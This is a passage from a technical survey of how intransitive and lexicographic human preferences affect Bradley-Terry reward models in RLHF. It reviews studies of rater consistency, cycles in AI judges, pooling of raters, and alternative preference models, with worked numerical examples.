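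That doesn't count against strict attribute orders, because Buyl and colleagues treat all the human labels in a dataset as coming from one annotator. If 70% of raters always put cruelty ahead of helpfulness and 30% always do the reverse, the supremacy is 0.7 even though no rater trades one principle off against the other. It could also be 0.7 if every rater weighed the two principles and cruelty usually mattered more. Separate records for each rater would help distinguish these cases, because in the first case each rater's supremacy would be close to 0 or 1. One of the other 19 principles, rather than either of these two, may also have settled the choice.

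Errors also make the results harder to interpret. When all the principles that distinguished between two responses favoured the same one, the human label still favoured the other 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Some of these mismatches will be raters' mistakes, some will be GPT-4o's, and others may reflect considerations missing from the list. If mismatches were equally common when principles conflicted, a principle that every rater always put first would win only about 71% of its conflicts in HH-RLHF.

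### Simulated annotators with two priorities

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that human preferences between texts violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, adding an option never changes the ratio between the chances of choosing two others. In their counterexample, which is similar to Debreu's Beethoven recordings, adding "feline" to the options "dog" and "cat" should take choices only from "cat".

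The example is persuasive, but the accompanying experiment used GPT-4 instead of human raters. All the answers it judged were to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote concise answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. As the annotator, GPT-4 was told to choose a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs learned to score the informative answers higher. When each choice instead included one concise answer and three informative ones, the reward model tended to score the concise answers higher, and its accuracy on test pairs fell below 50%.

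This is the similarity effect again. The 70% who want information split their choices among three similar answers, about 23% each, while the 30% who want brevity have only one answer to choose. Xu and colleagues suggest that breaking such choices into pairs might be more robust, though perhaps also flawed. One flaw is that concise answers still win more often. Choosing the concise answer counts as three wins over informative answers, but choosing an informative answer counts as only one win over the concise one. Per hundred choices, concise answers get 90 wins and informative answers get 70, so concise answers win 56% of the comparisons between the two types.

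The experiment helps show how a mixed population of raters would affect a reward model, but it provides no evidence that real raters are such a population.

### What search results can tell us

In a study of web search, *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2017) asked online workers which of two web documents was more relevant to a query. Workers judged every pair among 12 documents for each of 12 queries, which gives 66 pairs and 220 triples per query. At least three workers judged each pair, and a weighted majority vote decided the result.

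When workers had to pick one document, 96% of triples were transitive on average, and no query fell below 91%. Random choices would give 75%. Hui and Berberich cite an earlier study of six trained judges in which 99% of triples were transitive.

However, the choice of documents made a high figure likely. Each set had four irrelevant, four relevant and four highly relevant documents, so only 12 of the 220 triples came from a single grade. If workers always put the grades in the right order and chose at random between documents of the same grade, only three of the 220 triples would be circular on average, about 1.4%. Chatbot responses from the same model are probably closer in quality than these documents were.

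The figures were different when workers could call a tie. Overall, only 75% of triples were transitive.

| Triple | Average number per query | Share that were transitive |
|---|---|---|
| No ties | 47 | 98% |
| One tie | 108 | 90% |
| Two or three ties | 65 | 32% |

Most of the failures involve at least two ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A threshold would produce this pattern, but so would noise, because a majority of three workers can easily miss a small difference in one pair and catch it in another.

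A lexicographic semiorder would also require raters to break the ties on a second attribute that conflicts with the first. The 96% under forced choice suggests that this seldom happened with search results, where the question named a single criterion, relevance. Raters who choose the better chatbot response have more criteria they could use to break ties. The votes also combine several workers' judgments, so they can hide one worker's cycles or create a cycle that no worker had.

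### Raters who contradict themselves

Raters may just be inconsistent, rather than following a different rule. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one of the few direct checks of rater consistency. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%.

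People who had originally called a response "much better" still preferred it in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the second figure could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of those who changed their answer may have moved to a tie rather than reversed their preference.

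Still, in the true-and-error model, 68% agreement corresponds to a 20% chance of a mistake on each judgement. Two raters with identical preferences and that error rate would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. InstructGPT's labelers, on different tasks, agreed 72.6% of the time. Disagreement at that level needn't mean that raters have different priorities.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue more broadly that many annotations don't reflect settled preferences. In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses, they found 44 cases where the same person scored identical responses to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as *non-attitudes*, where the person has no real preference, and 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever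 considerations come to mind.

Non-attitudes are the real rival to elimination by aspects, while constructed preferences are largely compatible with it. One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer could look balanced or evasive, depending on which consideration was salient. Choices in Tversky's model vary for the same reason, since a different aspect can come first each time.

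The raters also scored single responses rather than choosing between two. Someone in a harsher mood may give both responses lower scores and still prefer the same one, so unstable scores don't necessarily mean unstable choices.

In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency doesn't simply cancel out. Part of that link may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The removed annotators may also have had a more permissive standard. Either way, the 18.6% measures how much the choice of raters matters, but not whether they go through attributes in order.

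### Data that could separate rules from mistakes

A simple way to tell elimination by aspects from carelessness is to show raters a response and the same response with one misspelling corrected. Someone who eliminates by aspects should always pick the corrected version if spelling matters to them at all, just as they would always pick a trip to Paris plus a dollar over the same trip without it. A careless rater would sometimes pick the misspelled version. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry model would choose almost at random, since the two scores are nearly equal.

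Detecting circular preferences takes more data. Suppose each rater judges all three pairs of a triple, with a 20% chance of a mistake on each. A rater with transitive preferences would produce a circular triple 16% of the time through mistakes alone, and a rater with circular preferences would do so 52% of the time. If 5% of raters had circular preferences, roughly what Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated for one group choosing between gambles, the share of circular triples would rise only from 16% to about 18%.

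Showing raters the three pairs twice makes it much easier to tell circular preferences from transitive ones. A transitive rater would produce the same cycle both times 1.7% of the time, compared with 26% for a circular rater. With 1,000 raters, you would expect about 17 repeated cycles if nobody had circular preferences and about 30 if 5% did. That would take 6,000 judgements, about a quarter of the number of written justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference. Researchers would have to write the responses for this test, as Tversky did with his options, so that accuracy rises in small steps as clarity falls.

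### Cycles in AI judges

Developers often use a language model instead of a human rater to compare responses. Such a judge keeps no memory between calls, so researchers can show it every pair repeatedly and in both orders. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this with two older OpenAI models in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took responses from three chatbots to each instruction in a standard test set and counted how often the judge's preferences were non-transitive. For GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was 4.0% when the chatbots clearly differed in quality and 8.5% when all three were similar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% regardless of how similar the chatbots were.

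Position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt, explains some of these cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged the judgements over both response orders and all instructions, they found no cycles among the chatbots overall.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a much higher figure, 67.96%, for the judge Qwen2.5-Max, but they measure the share of responses that belong to any group connected by a cycle, and they include ties. If a judge ranks 14 responses consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first, all 14 belong to one cyclic group. This measure then gives 100%, although only 12 of the 364 triples (3.3%) are circular.

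None of these rates applies to people. Wang and colleagues cite position bias of between 25% and 75% in AI judges, but their human annotators preferred the second response only about five percentage points more often than the first, possibly because the second responses were better.

### Seeing the same differences, choosing different winners

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a judge's decision into *perception* (which response has more of each attribute) and *prioritization* (how much each attribute counts). In the study, 21 AI judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges with severe position bias. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, though all 19 found the same plan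 more specific.

A small human study gave a similar result. Seven raters judged 21 cases on which AI judges had disagreed. Pairs of raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time, but on the attributes 92.8% of the time. Careless raters should disagree about attributes as well as winners, so carelessness doesn't explain this gap well. But judging one attribute is easier than judging everything at once, and the researchers had selected cases without an obvious winner.

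Although average agreement was high, it was lower on some important attributes. Among AI judges that picked different winners, agreement was 91.5% on harmfulness but only 64.2% on factual accuracy. If human raters are similar, two people who both put accuracy first could still choose different responses because they disagree about which one is accurate.

Raters who see the same differences but choose differently may consider the attributes in different orders or give them different weights. Cao and colleagues don't test which. They describe each AI judge's priorities with a weighted sum of its attribute judgements, which predicts about 82% of its choices. A weighted sum can reproduce a lexicographic order, so even a perfect fit wouldn't show that a judge trades attributes off. The 18% of choices it misses could equally be noise or a sign of some other rule.

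## What a Bradley-Terry reward model does with such judgements

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each response one score, whatever rule the raters follow. The easiest case to work out has a few responses to one prompt, unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and scores that can take any value. The loss is then lowest when each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

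sum over rivals B of predicted P(A over B) = sum over rivals B of actual P(A over B).

If A wins more often than its score predicts, raising the score lowers the loss, and if A wins less often, lowering the score does. Predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong, as long as the errors cancel out for each response.

A response with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so it must also have more actual wins. The fitted scores therefore rank the responses by total wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* and point out that ranking by total wins is the Borda count, a well-known voting rule.

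Ranking responses by total wins can give a different order from following the majority on each pair. The two orders agree if the choice rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, because a response that beats another then does at least as well as the other against every third response. Elimination by aspects guarantees only moderate stochastic transitivity, so the two orders may differ.

### Strict attribute orders

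Suppose a rater who puts accuracy first compares responses A, B and C, whose accuracy marks are 9, 8 and 1, and always picks the more accurate response in a pair. A Bradley-Terry model can always fit these choices more closely by widening the gaps between its scores, so no finite scores are best.

In practice, training stops at some point, or the developer adds a penalty on large scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. With λ at 0.01, the best scores for A, B and C are 2.57, 0 and −2.57. With λ at 0.001, they are 4.34, 0 and −4.34. The size of the gaps therefore depends on the developer's choice of λ. The clicks contain no information about how much the responses differ in accuracy, and the scores are evenly spaced even though B is one mark less accurate than A and seven marks more accurate than C.

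Mistakes make the scores finite. If the rater clicks on the wrong response 5% of the time, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are 2.31, 0 and −2.31, even without a penalty. These scores predict that A beats B 91% of the time and C 99% of the time, but both true rates are 95%. If the rater makes mistakes 20% of the time, the gaps between neighbours shrink to 0.97. So the gaps measure how careful the rater is, not how much better one response is than another.

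### Threshold cycles

The lexicographic semiorder described earlier, with a threshold on accuracy, produced a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each response wins one of its two comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model fits best when all three have the same score. Equal scores are also the best fit for a rater who tosses a coin, so the scores alone don't distinguish the two raters.

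Since no scores can fit a cycle, the most that any others could get right is two of the three pairs.

The training loss does little to reveal the cycle. If each response in the cycle beats the next two thirds of the time, equal scores give an average loss of 0.693, while predicting the exact rates would give 0.637. A developer who saw 0.693 might conclude that the raters had no preferences.

Adding a near-copy of one response can also break the tie in a balanced cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that near-copies of a competitor can distort Elo ratings, which use the same formula as Bradley-Terry. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of C to the cycle, and raters choose between C and the paraphrase at random. B now usually beats two rivals, and A usually loses to two. B's total rises to 1.67 wins out of 3, against 1.5 for C and 1.33 for A, so B gets the highest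 score even though the raters' preferences among A, B and C haven't changed.

### Elimination by aspects

In the example used to illustrate elimination by aspects, response X beats Y 62.5% of the time, Y beats Z 51.0% and X beats Z 54.5%. If raters compare each pair equally often, the win rates sum to 1.170 for X, 0.885 for Y and 0.945 for Z, and the best-fitting scores are 0.23, −0.16 and −0.07. The reward model therefore ranks Z above Y, although raters prefer Y to Z.

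| Pair | Actual rate | Rate the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Y over Z | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| X over Z | 54.5% | 57.5% |

Every prediction is wrong by three percentage points. The errors must all be the same size because each of the three responses takes part in two comparisons, and its two errors have to cancel.

Y resembles X, and overlap makes raters' choices more lopsided, so Y loses to X by a wider margin than Z does, which has nothing in common with X. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks Y last because of this wider margin, even though much of it comes from the overlap rather than from Y being a worse response.

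Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) describe a more extreme version of this in *On the Limitations of Elo*, whose subtitle calls real-world games "transitive, not additive". In their family of three-player games, player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, and player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. The majority results rank player 1 first, player 2 second and player 3 third, but if the margins differ enough, Elo rates player 2 highest.

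Such rates can easily arise with chatbot responses. Suppose raters prefer response R to draft D 60% of the time. They also prefer R 60% of the time to a copy of D with one misspelling, and they always prefer D to that copy. If each pair is compared once, R averages 1.2 wins and D averages 1.4, so D gets the higher score, whereas R would score higher if the misspelled copy were left out.

If the preference rates satisfy moderate transitivity, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to three responses, with every pair compared equally often, can't reverse a pair on which at least two thirds of raters agree. If A beats B at rate p, B's win rate against the third response can exceed A's by at most 1 − p. To reverse the pair, that advantage must be greater than A's lead of 2p − 1 in their direct comparison, which is possible only when p is below two thirds. With four responses the limit rises to three quarters,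 and it keeps rising with each added response.

### Which pairs raters compare

If the data fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, any set of pairs that connects all the responses gives the same scores. If the data don't fit, the scores depend on which pairs raters see. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the log-odds aren't additive, at least two ways of choosing pairs lead to different scores. Their proof uses selections in which only one chain of comparisons connects any two players. The model can then match every observed win rate, and it infers the others by adding log-odds along the chain.

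| Pairs that raters compare | X's score minus Y's | Y's score minus Z's | Fitted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0.38 | −0.08 | X, Z, Y |
| X–Y and X–Z | 0.51 | −0.33 | X, Z, Y |
| X–Y and Y–Z | 0.51 | 0.04 | X, Y, Z |
| X–Z and Y–Z | 0.14 | 0.04 | X, Y, Z |

The gap between X and Y ranges from 0.14 to 0.51, even though the raters and their weights stay the same. To get Y above Z while still using all three pairs, raters would have to compare Y with Z about four times as often as each of the other pairs. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since these figures already assume unlimited data.

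### Networks that share features

A neural reward model learns which features are associated with winning and applies this to other prompts, rather than fitting a separate score to each response. Many datasets have only two responses per prompt, and a single score gap can match any win rate between 0 and 100%. A network that treated every prompt separately could therefore fit all of those pairs, but it would be useless on new prompts.

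Once the network generalises, pairs from different prompts affect one another. If it has learned to recognise accurate responses with sources, accurate responses with a friendly tone, and brief responses, the conflict between X, Y and Z returns, even if no prompt had all three. The mix of pairs in the whole dataset determines the order. The model could rank Y above Z if the dataset has many comparisons between friendly and brief responses, and Z above Y if it has few.

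A Bradley-Terry reward model can handle an attribute order that depends on the prompt. Raters might put accuracy first for a medical question and style first for a birthday poem, and the model can weight the attributes accordingly because the prompt is part of its input. But it scores each response independently of the one it is compared with. If accuracy settles the choice between A and C, and clarity settles the choice between A and B, the model has to use the same score for A in both comparisons. Sometimes one set of scores fits all the judgements, but no set can fit a cycle, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

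Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how a network's representation of responses affects the fit. They split the avoidable loss into two parts. *Embedding loss* arises when the network can't distinguish responses that raters treat differently. *Agreement cost* arises when it can distinguish them but no scores fit the preferences. They bound the agreement cost from below using the sum of the log-odds around each triple of responses, which is zero if Bradley-Terry fits. If each response in a cycle of three beats the next one with probability 2/3, the sum is 3 × ln 2, or about 2.08.

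They argue that a richer representation reduces the first kind of loss but can increase the second, so an intermediate one may be best. Their example doesn't quite support this. It has a cycle of three responses and a coarse representation that makes two of them look identical. Equal scores are the best fit with either representation, so the total loss is the same, and the richer representation only moves loss from the first kind to the second. More generally, a network can give extra features zero weight, so adding them never raises the lowest loss it could reach.

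Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate size, in experiments with simulated preferences and with people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi. Imperfect fitting or the way they shortened the representations could explain this. Either way, making the network larger doesn't remove a cycle.

### Pooling raters with different priorities

Pooling raters' judgements can produce the same result as a threshold cycle. The three kettle raters went by accuracy, clarity and brevity respectively, and their pooled votes formed a cycle in which each response beat the next by two to one. The best fit gives all three responses the same score. Training a chatbot on these scores would not favour any of the three, although a reward model fitted to any one rater would score one response clearly highest.

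When the mix of raters is less even, the model ranks the responses correctly but gets the gaps between their scores wrong. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters went by accuracy and 20% by each of the other attributes, A beat B 80% of the time, B beat C 80% and A beat C 60%. The best-fitting scores are 0.58 for A, 0 for B and −0.58 for C. These predict rates of 64%, 64% and 76% for the same three comparisons, so each is off by 16 percentage points.

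Pooling also discards how much each rater cares. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users slightly prefer responses that leave out the Pell Grant, which aids low-income students. The minority who need the grant would benefit greatly from the information, but their choices count the same as anyone else's, so the reward model learns to give responses that mention it lower scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from comparisons alone.

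They also tested the effect of mixed criteria on real data. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty, and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Picks the more helpful response on harmless prompts |
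|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

If the developer wanted harmlessness to come first whenever the two conflict, the combined model doesn't do that. But the experiment can't show the order in which individual raters consider attributes, because the instructions specified which criterion to use.

### How often pooled preferences cycle

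Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, a set of scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three responses, so checking triples is enough. They randomly sampled mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses and found that about 6% produced a cycle.

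Their main theorem concerns larger sets of responses. If at least three raters each choose a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches 100% exponentially fast as n grows.

One cycle in a large set is a modest problem, though. If three raters rank responses at random, any given triple is circular in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, however many other responses there are. With four responses, the low end of InstructGPT's range, about one prompt in six (17%) would have at least one cycle. Nine responses contain 84 triples and would have between four and five cycles on average. Random ranking is a pessimistic assumption, since real raters often agree about which answer is terrible.

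Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to raters who favour some responses. Each response has a weight, and a rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, and the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

Under this assumption, however, the choice rates in the whole population fit Bradley-Terry exactly. The cycles come from sampling noise in small panels of raters, and for a fixed set of responses with unequal weights, they become rare as the panel grows. The theorem is therefore weak evidence against reward models, which are meant to describe people in general. The cycle from accuracy, clarity and brevity raters, by contrast, remains however many raters of each kind you add.

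### When the fit follows the majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that reward models work well in practice, even though ranking by total wins can override the majority, because developers usually collect only one judgement per pair. If every pair of responses to a prompt gets exactly one judgement, each response's total wins equal the number of rivals it beat. The fitted scores then reproduce the order of the judgements if that order is consistent, and a response that beats all its rivals always gets the highest score.

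But with one judgement per pair, the "majority" in this theorem is a single click. If a rater who eliminates by aspects judges X–Y, Y–Z and X–Z once each, the clicks match the true order X, Y, Z only 17% of the time. They form a cycle about 25% of the time, and in the other 58% they give a wrong order, which the reward model will learn.

When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing their judgements with one label for the majority winner. If every rater ranks all the responses, the scores then order them by how many others each one beats in a majority vote, which is known as the Copeland rule. For X, Y and Z, this gives the correct order. But a 51% majority produces the same label as a unanimous vote, so without a penalty the scores grow without limit, as they did for the error-free lexicographic rater.

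All of these results treat responses as candidates in an election. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters usually rank a fixed list of candidates, while each rater sees only a few of an unlimited number of possible responses. A reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged. A guarantee about the order of four responses in the dataset therefore provides little assurance about a fifth that the chatbot generates during training.

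### Linear rewards can reverse a unanimous preference

Theorists come closer to addressing the problem of unseen responses by making the score a weighted sum of features, and so additive in attributes. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) examines such rewards against two conditions. *Pareto optimality* requires that if every rater prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the scores to follow the majority order whenever such an order exists.

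Fitting a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, or with any of a broad family of convex losses, can violate both. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) summarise this result in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They found an incorrect value in the original proof but say it can be corrected.

A reward model can reverse a preference that every rater shares, for example when the raters are lexicographic. Suppose 90% of raters go by accuracy first and clarity second, and 10% do the opposite. They compare all six pairs of these four responses equally often.

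| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Fitted linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10 | 0 | 1.82 |
| S | 1 | 2 | −0.15 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |
| P | 0 | 10 | −1.66 |

S and Q tie on accuracy and S is clearer, so every rater prefers S. But the best-fitting weights are about 0.18 for each mark of accuracy and −0.17 for each mark of clarity, so Q scores higher. This happens because of the accuracy-first raters. They choose R over Q 90% of the time, when R is nine marks more accurate, and they choose Q over P just as often, when Q is only one mark more accurate and nine marks less clear. A weighted sum can make those two score gaps similar only by giving clarity a negative weight.

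Weights of 11 for accuracy and 1 for clarity would put all four responses in the majority order, so the features aren't the problem. Minimising the loss doesn't produce those weights because they imply very large gaps between scores, and the raters agree only 90% of the time. If each response could have any score, ranking by total wins would also give the right order: R, S, Q, P.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Nasipuri et al., 2026) shows that Pareto optimality and majority consistency still fail when the reward is a more flexible formula, a polynomial of limited degree. Pareto optimality holds if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction of the feature space, but majority consistency still fails. Real preference datasets are unlikely to be so balanced, because the responses come from chatbots whose strengths and weaknesses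 tend to be correlated.

Nasipuri and colleagues add a correction to each response's linear score, using the smallest corrections that satisfy both conditions. These corrections apply only to responses in the dataset, so a developer could score new responses only with the linear part. For this reason, the researchers also penalise the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset with separate labels for each annotator, the resulting linear reward had 16% fewer violations than a linear Bradley-Terry reward.

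### From wrong scores to a trained chatbot

The ideal chatbot gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward model's score for the response and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Errors in the gaps between scores therefore change how often the chatbot gives each response.

When 60% of raters are accuracy raters and 20% are of each other kind, the fitted scores for A, B and C are 0.58, 0 and −0.58. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the trained chatbot gives A 71% of the time, B 22% and C 7%. This order is correct, but the chatbot produces A ten times as often as C, although raters prefer A to C by only three to two. If the reward model had been fitted to A and C alone, the ratio would have been 2.25.

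With the error-free lexicographic rater, the developer's choice of λ has a similar effect. If β is 1, the chatbot gives A 13 times as often as B when λ is 0.01 and 77 times as often when λ is 0.001, even if the two responses differ by only one mark of accuracy.

As β gets smaller, the chatbot's choice of response depends less on the gaps and more on which response ranks first. With β at 0.1, the chatbot trained on the mixed raters' judgements gives A 99.7% of the time. Liu and colleagues concentrate on this limit, in which a fully optimised chatbot tends to give only one response to each prompt, even when some raters would have preferred another.

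Repeated rounds of training can make an error grow. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on the scores for X, Y and Z with β at 0.1, and it then gives X 94% of the time, Z 4% and Y 2%. If raters judge pairs of its new responses, nearly all the pairs with two different responses compare X with Y or Z. Refitting the reward model to these judgements raises Z's lead over Y from 0.08 to 0.30, although the raters haven't changed.

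Dong and colleagues analyse such repeated updates in general. They find no guarantee that either of their two costs falls from one round to the next. The process settles only if all the responses that the chatbot still produces have the same reward score.

### Is the right order enough?

Sun and colleagues would reply that many of these errors don't matter. A developer who picks the best of several responses needs only *order consistency*, which means the learned scores rank responses in the same order as the true scores. Their argument assumes that each response has a true score and that raters are more likely to choose correctly when the two true scores are further apart.

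A cycle violates the assumption because there is no true order to recover. Elimination by aspects violates it even though the total weights of the aspects do give a true order (6 for X, 5.2 for Y and 5 for Z). Raters choose correctly more often between X and Y, which are 0.8 apart, than between X and Z, which are 1.0 apart (62.5% against 54.5%). The Bradley-Terry fit then ranks Z above Y, so it fails even by the standard of order consistency.

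Sun and colleagues instead train an ordinary classifier to predict from a response alone whether it will win. This doesn't help here, because a response's chance of beating a random rival is its total wins divided by the number of rivals. Z wins 47% of its comparisons and Y wins 44%, so the classifier also wrongly ranks Z above Y.

Choosing the order that agrees with the most clicks would work. The order X, Y, Z agrees with 56.0% of clicks and X, Z, Y with 55.4%. A developer would need a great many comparisons to detect such a small difference. Maximising the number of correct predictions is also difficult with a neural network, because small changes to the scores usually leave that number the same.

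Their guarantee that matching raters' choices leads to the right order also requires the reward model to match more than 85% of those choices. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair of raters agreed at that rate, even a model that always predicted the majority choice would match at most about 84% of individual judgements.

Still, the reply is partly right about best-of-several selection. In the X, Y, Z example, the developer would correctly pick X whenever it was available. The error affects only prompts where the choice is between Y and Z, and it replaces a response that wins 51% of the time with one that wins 49%. The misspelled draft causes a larger error, since it leads the developer to pick D over a response that 60% of raters prefer.

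## Preference models that allow cycles or attribute rules

The Bradley-Terry model can't reproduce a cycle because a response keeps the same score whatever raters compare it with. One alternative is to train a network that reads both responses together and predicts which one the rater will choose. It can learn any pattern of choices, including cycles. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out that its prediction can change when the two responses swap places, and that it has to run once for every pair. Ranking nine responses takes 36 runs, whereas a reward model needs nine. Most other alternatives therefore process each response separately and change only the rule for comparing the results.

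### Comparing each pair on its salient features

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, suggest that people who compare two options often look only at the features that stand out. In their salient-feature model,

log-odds of x over y = Σ wₖ(xₖ − yₖ), summed over the features k in τ(x, y).

Here xₖ is the value of feature k for option x, wₖ is the weight of that feature, and τ(x, y) is the set of features that people use to compare x and y. If τ always contains every feature, this is a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum.

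Bower and Balzano use τ to select the t features on which the two options differ most. Suppose t is 1, all the weights are 1, and responses A, B and C score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on accuracy, clarity and brevity. A and B differ most on clarity, where B leads by two points, so B wins 88% of the time. C beats B on brevity and A beats C on accuracy, also 88% of the time. The choices form a strong cycle, although all three responses have the same total score.

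Other choices of τ give other rules. If τ contains only accuracy when the accuracy gap exceeds a threshold, and only clarity otherwise, the formula becomes a lexicographic semiorder with random mistakes. However, the researcher has to supply τ, because the model learns the weights but not which features people attend to.

Bower and Balzano assume that people have one underlying ranking based on all the features, and that pairwise comparison distorts it. After fitting the weights, a developer who needs a single reward can therefore drop τ and score each option on all the features. This makes sense only if raters would use all the features given the chance, and a rater who follows a semiorder on principle would not.

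Bower and Balzano tested the salient-feature model on judgements of how compact US legislative districts look. In one triple, people chose district A over B every time, B over C 67% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. The training data had 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs, with 27 features per district. They then compared the fitted ranking with people's own rankings in seven other datasets, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The salient-feature model did better than a linear Bradley-Terry model in six of the seven, in one case by 0.48 to 0.20. It also did better in six of the seven than a Bradley-Terry model that used a small neural network to compute scores, though twice by only 0.02.

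Cycles probably don't explain this. Among the 48 triples for which the training data had all three pairs, 17 violated strong stochastic transitivity and three violated the moderate form, but none violated the weak form. Elimination by aspects would produce a similar pattern, except for the three moderate violations, which could be noise.

On a second dataset, in which people judged which of two shoes looked more sporty, comfortable, open or pointy, the salient-feature model did no better than linear Bradley-Terry. The features were 960 numbers that computer-vision software extracted from photographs. People are unlikely to compare shoes on whichever of those numbers differs most, and the internal features of a language model would raise the same problem.

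### Embeddings instead of scores

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues gives each response a list of numbers, called an embedding, in place of a single score. With two numbers per response, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the formula is

log-odds of A over B = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Longer embeddings add one such term for each additional pair of numbers. The product is *skew-symmetric*, meaning that swapping A and B flips its sign, so the probabilities that A is preferred to B and B to A always add up to one. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

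An embedding of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. Response A is more likely to beat response B when B's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's. Three arrows a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle, and if each has a length of 0.89, each response beats the next two thirds of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough embeddings can reproduce any pairwise rates among a finite set of responses, provided no rate is 0 or 100%. Their proof uses embeddings with twice as many numbers as there are responses, but in practice they used between two and eight numbers and let the prompt determine how much each pair of numbers counts.

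The researchers trained this model and a Bradley-Terry model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested both on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. When both were built on Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, the best version of the new model scored 82.3% and the Bradley-Terry model scored 74.9%. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gap shrank to 91.9% against 90.6%.

These gains provide little evidence about cycles. Each RewardBench item has one response that should win and one that should lose, so a model that gives each response a single score could in principle get every item right. The gains may have come from the embeddings being easier to train, particularly with the smaller network.

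### A dataset built to contain cycles

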